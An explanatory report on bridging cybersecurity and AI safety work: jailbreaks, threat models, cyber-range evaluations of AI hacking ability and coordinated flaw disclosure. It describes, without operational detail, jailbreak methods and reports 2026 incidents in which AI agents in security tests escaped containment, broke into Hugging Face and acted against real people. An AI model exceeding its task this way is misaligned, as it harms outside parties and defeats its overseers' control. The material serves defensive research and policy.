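# How cybersecurity and AI safety researchers can work together against hostile uses of AI

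## The two fields and what each can contribute

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and the data on them from people who want to break in, steal or disrupt. AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from capable AI systems, whether somebody misuses them or they behave in ways nobody wanted. The cybersecurity community (researchers, companies, response teams, officials and software maintainers) and the AI safety field developed separately, and for a long time they had little use for each other. That changed when AI models became able to find and attack weaknesses in software. People now use such models to carry out attacks or speed them up, which is hostile human use. There was also a clear case of hostile autonomous action in July 2026, when AI agents (models that work through long tasks with software tools) broke into another company's computers without being told to.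 Defending against either kind of attack requires knowledge of both how break-ins work and how AI models behave, which few people have.

### How attacks work and what ends them

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker could use. A textbook example is a website that inserts whatever visitors type in its search box directly into a database command. Someone who types a fragment of database language instead of a product name may get back the whole customer list. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability, in this case the exact text to type into the search box. A breach happens when an attacker uses the exploit on a real site, copies the data, finds a password in it and logs in to another machine, which may be far more valuable than the first. Security people classify the damage by three properties: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters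 data or programs without permission) and availability (the system works when its users need it).

A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here it might be a few lines that make the database treat the visitor's text as plain text. The patch protects nobody until somebody installs it, so CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide*, an introduction from the oldest coordinating body in cybersecurity, lists distributing and deploying patches as separate steps after finding and fixing. A company that runs its software on its own servers can often protect most customers quickly. Software on customers' machines stays vulnerable until each customer installs the patch, and some household devices need new firmware or physical replacement, which may never happen.

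AI models bring a second kind of weakness. A language model trained on a vast body of text can answer harmful questions as well as harmless ones, so its developer adds safeguards to stop it from giving harmful help. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. The developer collects many requests that the model should refuse and trains it further until it seldom answers them. Separate filters may check incoming requests and outgoing answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. It can be a story in which a character explains the forbidden thing, or a string of near-gibberish that another program has computed for the purpose.

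A jailbreak is much like an exploit, except that developers can't repair it by correcting a faulty line of code. More training can make a known jailbreak fail without ruling out the next variant. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes an older, related attack, in which a tiny alteration to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. Researchers have studied this attack for over a decade and made little progress against it. Cybersecurity also has a few problems with no general patch, including Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. The industry blocks known exploits, makes new ones harder to develop and puts other defences around the weak part. AI developers are in much the same position.

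### Where the two fields came from

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. Within the month DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a coordination centre set up at Carnegie Mellon University. This was CERT/CC, the first of what are now many computer emergency response teams. It has handled reports of vulnerabilities ever since through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a problem tells those who can fix it first, and tells the public after a fix or an agreed period, called the embargo. CERT/CC summarises the process as two questions: what to do with the knowledge, and who else needs it. The finder keeps asking them until no further action is needed and everyone who needs to know has been told.

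The norm took decades of argument to establish. As late as 2004, CERT/CC caused controversy by advising people to use a different browser while the most popular one had a security vulnerability. Its staff still find that companies new to the process go through something like the stages of grief.

The cybersecurity community includes security staff in ordinary companies, employees of firms that sell security products, independent researchers and government agencies. Maintainers, the often unpaid people responsible for open-source software, do much of the repair work. Most of the money comes from organisations paying for their own protection, through staff or purchases, and governments fund agencies and some response teams. Success is concrete, such as when users have installed a patch, or an intruder is out and the service is running again. Failure is usually concrete too, and defenders learn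 something from each real attack that helps them prepare for the next.

The AI safety field began with hypothetical systems. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace its prominence to the mid-2000s, when researchers worried about a machine with general or superhuman intelligence and wanted to keep it controllable and its goals compatible with human ones. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* moved the discussion towards accidents in the machine learning of the time, such as a system that does its task but damages something else in the process. After chatbots reached the public, the field also took on deployed products. It now tests models for dangerous abilities, builds safeguards and studies why models misbehave.

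The AI safety field remains small, with roughly 1,100 people working in it full-time in 2025, a little over half of them on technical research. They work for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), non-profits, universities and government institutes. Developers and a handful of philanthropies supply much of the money, so some of the people who evaluate frontier models depend on the companies that make them. Success is hard to measure because the field is trying to prevent a catastrophe without precedent. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as how often a model refuses requests, what it can do in a test, and whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved.

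### The security mindset

Cybersecurity people talk of a "security mindset", the habit of looking at any design and asking how somebody would break it. The reason for the habit is partly mathematical. Write $L(\theta, x)$ for the harm that results when a model with internal settings $\theta$ receives an input $x$. One can then try to make the model good on average over the inputs $D$ that ordinary use produces, or good against the worst input in the set $A$ that an attacker could send:

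$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\theta \; \max_{x \in A} \; L(\theta, x)$$

Qi and colleagues associate safety work with average-case performance and security work with the worst case. An attacker who knows what triggers a fault can produce it every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million uses. A safeguard that stops 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests therefore does well on average, but it fails in the worst case as soon as someone can find the request that gets through and repeat it. In security research, a single attack that adapts to a defence is often enough to discredit it.

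Safeguards that attackers can break still reduce accidental harm, and Qi and colleagues don't conclude that they are worthless. Training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, so the two goals sometimes compete. Much of the confusion about whether a safeguard "works" arises because people use different halves of the formula above.

Researchers in AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intended, took up the security mindset early. A capable system searching hard for a way to reach its goal will exploit any gap in the rules much as an attacker would, even without malice. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an adversary will probably engineer any serious failure before it can arise by itself, which would make ordinary security problems good practice for later ones. For years the comparison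 had an obvious weakness, because real attackers left traces to study while the AI adversary was only imagined, but AI systems have now left such traces too.

### Safety and security

Many branches of engineering distinguish safety from security. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that in systems engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing something in the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. Qi and colleagues also distinguish the two mainly by the direction of harm.

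Lin and colleagues instead sort problems by intent, with accidents under safety and attacks under security. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that either noise on the line or an attacker, Eve, could alter. The two threats look alike to Bob but need different tools. To guard against noise, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the calculation and notices if anything has changed. This doesn't work against Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared with Bob.

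Under both tests, direction of harm and intent, a self-driving car that misreads a rainy road is a safety problem and a thief who copies a company's model is a security problem. The tests give different results for misuse, such as when a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with an attack. By direction of harm, this is both a safety and a security problem, because the criminal has broken the safeguard, which is part of the system, and the damage then falls on the outside world. By intent, it is a security problem. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety.

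The choice of test affects what people think is worth fixing. Critics of jailbreak research say that a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous, and that a jailbreak matters little if a web search finds the same text. Qi and colleagues reply from a security perspective that a safeguard anyone can break has failed, regardless of how dangerous today's answers are, and that it is better to learn to protect safeguards before models become more dangerous. This is a good reason to do the research, but it does not show that every jailbreak deserves an urgent response.

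Khlaaf also criticizes the AI safety field for treating a system as safe when it does what its makers or users intend. In Khlaaf's view, intent belongs among a system's requirements, and safety is about the harm that may follow even when the system meets them. For example, a self-driving car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a set limit. This distinction matters for hostile use, where the harm comes from a model doing what its user intends.

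Loose use of the terms "safety" and "security" has had practical effects. Qi and colleagues found that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. They also counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model, and none of the five referred to attacks on AI. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas, which once complicated talks on nuclear weapons and could also complicate talks on AI.

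The meaning of "AI security" has also changed. Ten years ago it mostly meant research on inputs that fool classifiers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses it for everything from guarding models against theft to containing AI agents that might turn on their operators, which is a core concern of the AI safety field. The experts consulted for the paper ranked a standard vocabulary ninth among the most cost-effective measures and left it out of the ten most important. Only 14 people took part in the scoring workshop, but their ranking seems about right, because shared terms are useful and take few resources to develop but can't replace joint work.

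Neither test works for one kind of event. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards off, when agents running on them escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary security incident, because an intruder was in its systems. For OpenAI, it was a safety failure, because its own system had harmed somebody outside. Intent doesn't settle the matter either. No person meant to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was an accident, but the agents looked for vulnerabilities and exploited them, and a safeguard against accidental errors, such as a checksum, would not have stopped them. OpenAI's technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment.

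Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejects the word "rogue" for the agents: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." This is close to Khlaaf's point about systems that cause harm while pursuing their assigned goals.

### What each field has that the other lacks

The cybersecurity community's most obvious asset is its knowledge of real attackers. Its members share threat intelligence (information about who is attacking, how, and what traces they leave) and use it to decide which weaknesses to look for. They also have rehearsed procedures for responding to incidents, and disclosure practices that let strangers pass on dangerous information without being sued.

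The AI safety field has borrowed the term "red team" from cybersecurity, where it means a group that plays the attacker with permission, but has adopted much less of the practice. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on red-teaming AI with 69 on red-teaming ordinary systems. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory agreement with the host organisation, the scanning or the analysis of vulnerabilities that are routine in cybersecurity. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Papers are an imperfect guide to what professionals do, but such a clear gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers once told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

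Cybersecurity's disclosure practice assumes a vendor who can fix the problem, so it will have to change to work for AI. When CERT/CC published a notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, is open to manipulation, it had nobody in particular to notify. The inventors of the method do not run the products, and outsiders sometimes cannot tell which products use it.

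The AI safety field contributes knowledge of the models themselves. Many of its members work at frontier developers or have agreements with them, so they can examine models before release and with safeguards off, and can read the reasoning that models write as they work. Outside security researchers usually have access only to the public product and, as Sinha and colleagues note, often have no legal protection for probing it in good faith.

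Researchers in the field also know how to measure what a model can do. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in popular software. In each task, the model has to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. In May 2026 the best model succeeded on 157. Building a test like this requires security knowledge, and running it is only worthwhile with access to the strongest models.

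AI safety researchers also contribute the study of behaviour that nobody intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, trying to understand the agents' conduct. An ordinary breach inquiry establishes how the intruder got in, but this one examined what the intruder was trying to do and how hundreds of copies of it came to cooperate. Cybersecurity has few methods for answering those questions. The closest is its work on insider threats, which deals with employees who already have access.

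Some people would rather keep the fields apart, arguing that AI systems differ in kind from other software, that flaws in them need their own disclosure centres and reward schemes, and that cybersecurity's rules would impose the wrong structure on a subject that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the code around it. Several of them work at the Software Engineering Institute, which also houses CERT/CC, so in preferring to extend cybersecurity's institutions they are favouring their own. Their answer is convincing for hostile human use but weaker for hostile autonomous action, where there may be no attacker to imitate and the cause may lie in how a developer trained the model.

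### Where they already meet

In July 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and a Stanford programme brought together security practitioners, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials. Most participants agreed that the people who study attacks on AI and the people who defend ordinary systems should work together more closely and try extending existing security processes to AI before inventing new ones. Three years later, Sinha and colleagues still described the two communities as working mostly independently.

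There are some standing places where they meet:

- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, including for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* brings the member firms' security specialists together with outside experts to agree on threats, tests and the level of hacking ability that should trigger extra precautions. Experts review everything before publication, in case it helps attackers.
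- Security teams inside frontier developers guard the models against theft, look for customers who misuse them and respond when something goes wrong. Gekker and colleagues estimate that private investment could protect a developer against highly sophisticated attackers within two to three years, and that holding off the best-funded states would take at least five years and a government's help.
- Specialist organisations supply people to both sides. The authors of *AI Security Priorities* come from the policy institute RAND, the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, the security company Palo Alto Networks and Irregular, a firm that tests models for frontier developers and would, as the paper discloses, stand to gain from several of its recommendations.

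## Choosing shared threats despite different time horizons

Before the two fields can work together, they have to agree on which problems to work on. They look for problems in different ways and often disagree about how soon a problem must arrive to deserve funding now.

### Starting from an adversary or from a harm

A security team usually begins with a threat model, a statement of who might attack what, how, and with what result. Safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis, naming a harm and looking for every condition that could lead to it. Khlaaf calls such a condition a hazard, and defines risk as the hazard's probability combined with its severity. A threat is an event that could damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Such an event can also lead to harm, so Khlaaf treats threats as one kind of hazard and argues that a hazard analysis can often include the threat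 model.

A water utility might give an AI agent a login to its control system to adjust the pumps and the chlorine dose. The security team would list possible attackers. A criminal gang wants a ransom and might steal the agent's password. A hostile state wants the power to interrupt supply and might hide instructions to the agent in a supplier's maintenance document. The team would trace each path from initial access through to the pumps and look for the easiest place to block it. It might replace the password with one that expires every hour, and stop the agent from reading outside documents while it controls the pumps.

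The safety engineers would start with the outcome "unsafe water reaches homes" and work backwards. The wrong chlorine dose would cause it, as would a loss of pressure, which can let dirty groundwater into the pipes. A thief with the password could cause either problem. So could a broken sensor that gives the agent false readings, or an instruction to cut energy costs, which the agent follows by running the pumps less. The engineers would probably fit limits on the dose and the pressure in hardware that the agent can't change, which helps whatever the cause.

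Each method has gaps. Theft of customer records doesn't appear under "unsafe water", and an attacker who discovers the hardware limit will look for a way round it, unlike a broken sensor. Khlaaf also concedes that nobody can yet put good probabilities on the failures of a machine learning model, because its design determines how it learns and not what it learns. The threat model misses the energy-saving agent because there is no adversary. Analysts can treat the agent itself as the adversary, and the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked threat models of "AI self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure it runs on, fifth for cost-effectiveness. But treating the agent as an adversary requires guessing what it is trying to achieve, and the energy-saving agent is only trying to do its job.

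*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) combines security and safety in a single catalogue. The technical half divides 19 attacker objectives into 40 techniques, and the other half lists 25 categories of harmful content. An agent that lowers the water pressure to save electricity would be hard to place in either half, because it has no attacker behind it and writes no harmful content. It seems better to start with the harms, and then have the security team build a threat model for each one that an attacker could cause.

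The two fields' written priorities overlap a good deal, though their disagreement about timing is harder to resolve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for better threat models, harder tests of hacking ability, faster patching of critical infrastructure and shared reports of serious incidents. Gekker and colleagues' experts also ranked sharing information about incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

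### How far ahead each field looks

A head of security must answer for this quarter's breaches and mostly prepares for attackers who are already active. Many AI safety researchers justify their work by pointing to systems they expect years from now. Researchers have surveyed the two fields separately, but nobody seems to have asked both the same question about timing, so the size of the gap is unknown.

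On the security side, 51% of chief information officers thought AI-powered attacks were likely within 12 months, according to research the security company LevelBlue published in February (SecurityBrief, *CIOs brace for AI-led cyber attacks but feel unready*, 2026). In March 2026 the consultancy BCG and its partner GLG surveyed 302 security chiefs, who expected AI adoption to push up their spending for another one to two years before budgets returned to normal. The security vendor Panaseer asked security leaders about a longer period, and 76% agreed that today's security and risk models would be almost unrecognisable within five years.

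*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts gave anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds. They estimated a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if organisations carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For cyberattacks and weapons, which the survey combined, the estimate stayed above 10% even with pragmatic precautions. The panel covered AI expertise broadly, so these are not the views of the AI safety field alone.

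The surveys suggest that security leaders can expect enormous change and still budget for a short disruption. They don't show that security people look one year ahead and AI people five, because whoever wrote each question chose the period. Security leaders gave dramatic answers when Panaseer asked them about five years. The results also call for some caution because LevelBlue and Panaseer sell products to worried executives.

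Government agencies' time horizons fall somewhere in between. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and its *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

The time horizons moved closer together in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, caught up at finding bugs. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*,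 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a delay of six to ten months in 2025. AISI warned that open models might not match the spring's unusually large jump on the same schedule.

OpenAI's experience is an example of a distant concern becoming a current one. In December 2023, the company published thresholds for dangerous abilities, well before any model came near them. OpenAI calls a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, among other tests, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met this threshold.

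Real-world attacks followed more slowly. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned of a transformation in cyber operations within months. By late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency's judgement deserves weight because it gets incident reports from many organisations, but counts of AI-assisted attacks are poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that incident reports rarely show whether AI caused a change in attacks. BCG found that 89% of companies reported AI-enabled attacks in the past year, though it is unclear how a company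 would know that a model had written the email or script used against it.

AI models have also now taken hostile action autonomously. The Hugging Face break-in was one of several cases over the summer in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in one of the institute's own hacking tests, in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and spent the following weeks tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

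### What cyber ranges can and cannot show

Researchers with different time horizons can still study the same test, such as a cyber range, a simulated network where people or AI agents can attack real software without hurting anyone. The designers set up machines, accounts and defences, give the agent a starting point and a goal, and record how far it gets. The agent has to find its way from one machine to the next and recover from its own mistakes, whereas a benchmark such as ExploitGym sets separate problems about single vulnerabilities.

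AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in the spring of 2026 a late version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. An earlier comparison of seven models, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that each doubling of the computing power used in a run added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau.

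Neither network had meaningful defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a simulated network that was meant to be harder. Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two fields produced the test together: the US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no account, and must recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

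*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The NCSC responded by warning that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

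Some conditions made the agents' task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as well as a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, which didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach internal services sooner than the designers intended. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment found in most companies. However, AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could make the agents more successful. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* instead studied how much AI helps a person, using a randomised trial of 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI tools.

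The most important omission is an active defender. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody, human or AI, watched for alerts or responded to them. An agent that spends 15 hours on trial and error creates a lot of activity that defenders could detect. If each step of a 32-step attack had a 3% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acted on, the agent would finish undisturbed in $0.97^{32}$, or about 38%, of its attempts. At 10% per step, it would finish undisturbed in about 3%. We can't tell which figure is closer to the truth from a range without active defenders.

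Some evidence suggests that AI models' stealth lags behind their ability to exploit vulnerabilities. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing firm Irregular scored the model at 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but at only 52% for evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although the same model later beat AISI's "hardened" network. The two organisations evidently define "hardened" differently, and a shared definition would make such results more useful to security teams.

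The trend in models' hacking ability may matter more for planning than any single result. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. If this time doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{24/d}$ in two years. In November 2025 AISI put $d$ at 8 months, which gives a factor of 8. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which gives about 34. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and did so well on the longest tasks that the test could hardly measure their ability. AISI doesn't offer these trends as a forecast.

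The Frontier Model Forum disputes that there was a sudden jump. It cites a largely accurate forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. But that test doesn't measure hacking, and the forum represents the companies that build the models, so AISI's measurements are the better guide here. Even on the forum's account, though, a security team could have foreseen much of this a year ahead.

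### A rule for choosing projects

The two fields don't need to settle their disagreement about timing before they can choose joint projects. They can look for work that is worth its cost on either view. For a horizon of $H$ years, the value of a project is

$$V_H = \sum_{t=1}^{H} p_t \, L_t \, \delta^{\,t-1} - C$$

$p_t$ is the chance that the threat is active in year $t$, $L_t$ is the loss the project would avert that year if the threat is active, and $C$ is the project's cost. The discount factor $\delta$ makes later benefits count for less. The table compares three projects over two years and over ten, with $\delta = 0.9$. The numbers are invented for illustration, and dollar amounts are in millions.

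| Project | Chance threat is active | Loss averted if active | Cost | Value over 2 years | Value over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month triage team | 80% | 10, in year 1 only | 2 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Three-year rewrite of critical code | 60% | 20 a year from year 4 | 30 | −30.0 | +15.6 |
| Research on agents that attack unprompted | 30% | 25 a year from year 2 | 5 | +1.8 | +36.3 |

The triage team, which checks incoming vulnerability reports and decides what to handle first, produces more value than the research over two years, but the research comes out well ahead over ten. With a fixed budget, the options should be compared by value per dollar, and on that measure the triage team still leads over two years and the research over ten. The rewrite produces more total value than the triage team over ten years, but much less per dollar.

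Under the rule, the fields would jointly pay for the triage team and the research, because both have positive net value on either horizon, but not for the rewrite. Its supporters could pay for it themselves or divide it into smaller projects. If a quarter of the code accounted for three quarters of the losses, and programmers could replace that part in the first year, the smaller project would cost 7.5 and avert losses of 15 a year from year 2. Its two-year value would be $0.6 \times 15 \times 0.9 - 7.5 = +0.6$, so it would narrowly qualify.

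By this formula, the research breaks even over two years if the chance that unprompted attacks are an active threat is about 22%. A security chief who put that chance at 5% in 2025 would have calculated a value of −3.9 and rejected the project. After the summer's incidents, the same person might put the chance high enough to accept it, without caring any more about the distant future than before.

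The inputs are judgements, and some are little better than guesses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. The effect on rare catastrophes is even harder to estimate. If the research cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.01 percentage points, that alone would add $10 million a year, more than the whole expected yearly benefit in the table. Nobody can measure a change that small, so it is sensible to calculate the values with and without the catastrophe, and to be suspicious of a project that passes only when the catastrophe is included. The benefit is also spread across many organisations, so each has a reason to let others pay for the research.

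### Reasons to keep the fields apart

Some people in AI safety may reasonably worry that joint work will draw attention away from long-term risks. The field is so small that urgent bugs could easily take up all its time, and funders can count fixed bugs more easily than prevented catastrophes. The selection rule makes the problem worse because it rejects any work whose benefits come only after the short horizon ends. Work on models that don't exist yet would fail the rule almost by definition, but it still needs to be done. The rule should therefore apply only to a joint budget, not to each field's own budget.

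Security teams have the opposite complaint, that exotic AI threats distract from ordinary breaches. The NCSC's November warning supports them. The agency noted that none of the weaknesses in the recent AI-assisted attacks was new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. An organisation that is months behind on patches has no time to study the motives of AI models. The complaint is a good reason to choose joint projects carefully but a weak reason to avoid them, because the same basic measures often help against both criminals and stray AI agents. In most of the summer's incidents, the models got into real systems by simple means, including reusing exposed passwords, and changing an exposed password locks out criminals and agents alike.

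The loss of independent viewpoints is harder to answer. Suppose two teams each miss 30% of the serious threats. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 9%. If they have learned to think alike, together they could miss as much as 30%, in which case the second team adds nothing. When a security team adopts the AI safety field's assumptions, or the reverse, the two may agree more often but notice fewer threats.

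Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, make a similar argument about AI safety and AI ethics, so it applies to cybersecurity only by analogy. They accept that separate communities can pursue independent lines of research that forcing them together would dilute, but they favour "critical bridging", in which the two sides work on shared problems while keeping their disagreements in the open. Of 3,555 papers, they classed only 59 as doing this and 95.4% as disengaged. The 95.4% figure probably overstates the hostility between the fields, since a paper can count as disengaged just because it never mentions the other field, which is normal for specialised research.

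The analogy is imperfect because AI safety and AI ethics compete for much the same attention and funding, and they differ over moral and political values. Cybersecurity has its own customers and budgets, and it disagrees with AI safety more about evidence and timing. That should make cooperation easier, but groupthink is still possible. An easy precaution, based on Saeri and colleagues' anonymous first round, is for each team to write its own list of threats and estimates before it sees the other's.

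## Building a channel for reporting flaws in AI models

Outsiders find many of the flaws in commercial software, and cybersecurity has an established procedure, called coordinated disclosure, for reporting them to the people who can fix them. An outsider who finds a flaw in an AI model often has nowhere to report it. Most proposals for fixing this start from coordinated disclosure, though some of its steps work badly for AI.

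### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Suppose a researcher opens a damaged image file on a hospital scanner, and the software crashes in a way that would let an attacker take over the machine. The procedure then runs roughly as follows.

1. The researcher finds the problem and tests it only far enough to prove that it is real. Copying patient records would prove it too, but would harm the people the researcher wants to protect.
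2. The researcher reports it to the manufacturer's security contact, giving the software version, the steps that cause the crash and what an attacker could gain.
3. The manufacturer's staff triage the report. They repeat the steps, check whether they already know about the problem and judge how serious it is.
4. They notify everyone affected. If the faulty code comes from a free image library that printers and phones also use, the library's maintainer and the other manufacturers need to know. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact them all and get them to agree on an embargo.
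5. The maintainer fixes the library, the manufacturers build the patch into their products, and customers install it.
6. The manufacturers publish an advisory with a CVE number, a catalogue entry that lets everybody refer to the same vulnerability by the same name. The researcher gets credit and can publish the details.

If a manufacturer ignores the report, the researcher can go to CERT/CC or publish alone, which gives companies a reason to act. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up patching. Governments now rely on the procedure too. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have one.

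### Where AI flaws differ

Developers' usage policies forbid attempts to get harmful answers out of a model, so a researcher who tests whether a safeguard works may be breaking the rules. In cybersecurity, many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer safe harbour.

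New laws may not help. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten US state bills on frontier AI. The bills regulate developers, not researchers. But Michigan's bill directs developers to plan for a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model", and a researcher who uses a model to sort through network scan results might reasonably worry that their work would look like such an attack.

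Reports are also harder to write. The scanner crashes every time it opens the damaged file, whereas a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. A screenshot of one bad answer therefore proves little, and Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reporters state how often the bad output appears. If a method works with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in $n$ tries is

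$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. If a fix leaves that rate unchanged, a developer who tests it with only 20 tries has an 82% chance of seeing the attack fail every time, even though an attacker with a simple script would soon get through.

Someone who finds a jailbreak may have to notify many companies, because a jailbreak for one company's model often works on its competitors' models and on products that other firms have built on them. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, points out that people who report a problem in one system aren't checking whether others share it. There is also no single maintainer who can fix the flaw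 for everyone, as there is with the image library.

Fixes for flaws in AI models are often only partial. Users often can't tell which version of a model they are talking to, so a researcher who retries an attack and fails doesn't know whether the developer fixed anything. When a developer fixes an open-weight model, people who have already downloaded it still have the unfixed copy. This makes it hard to decide when an embargo should end. The details of a software bug are nearly harmless once everyone has patched it, but a partly fixed jailbreak remains a good starting point for the next one.

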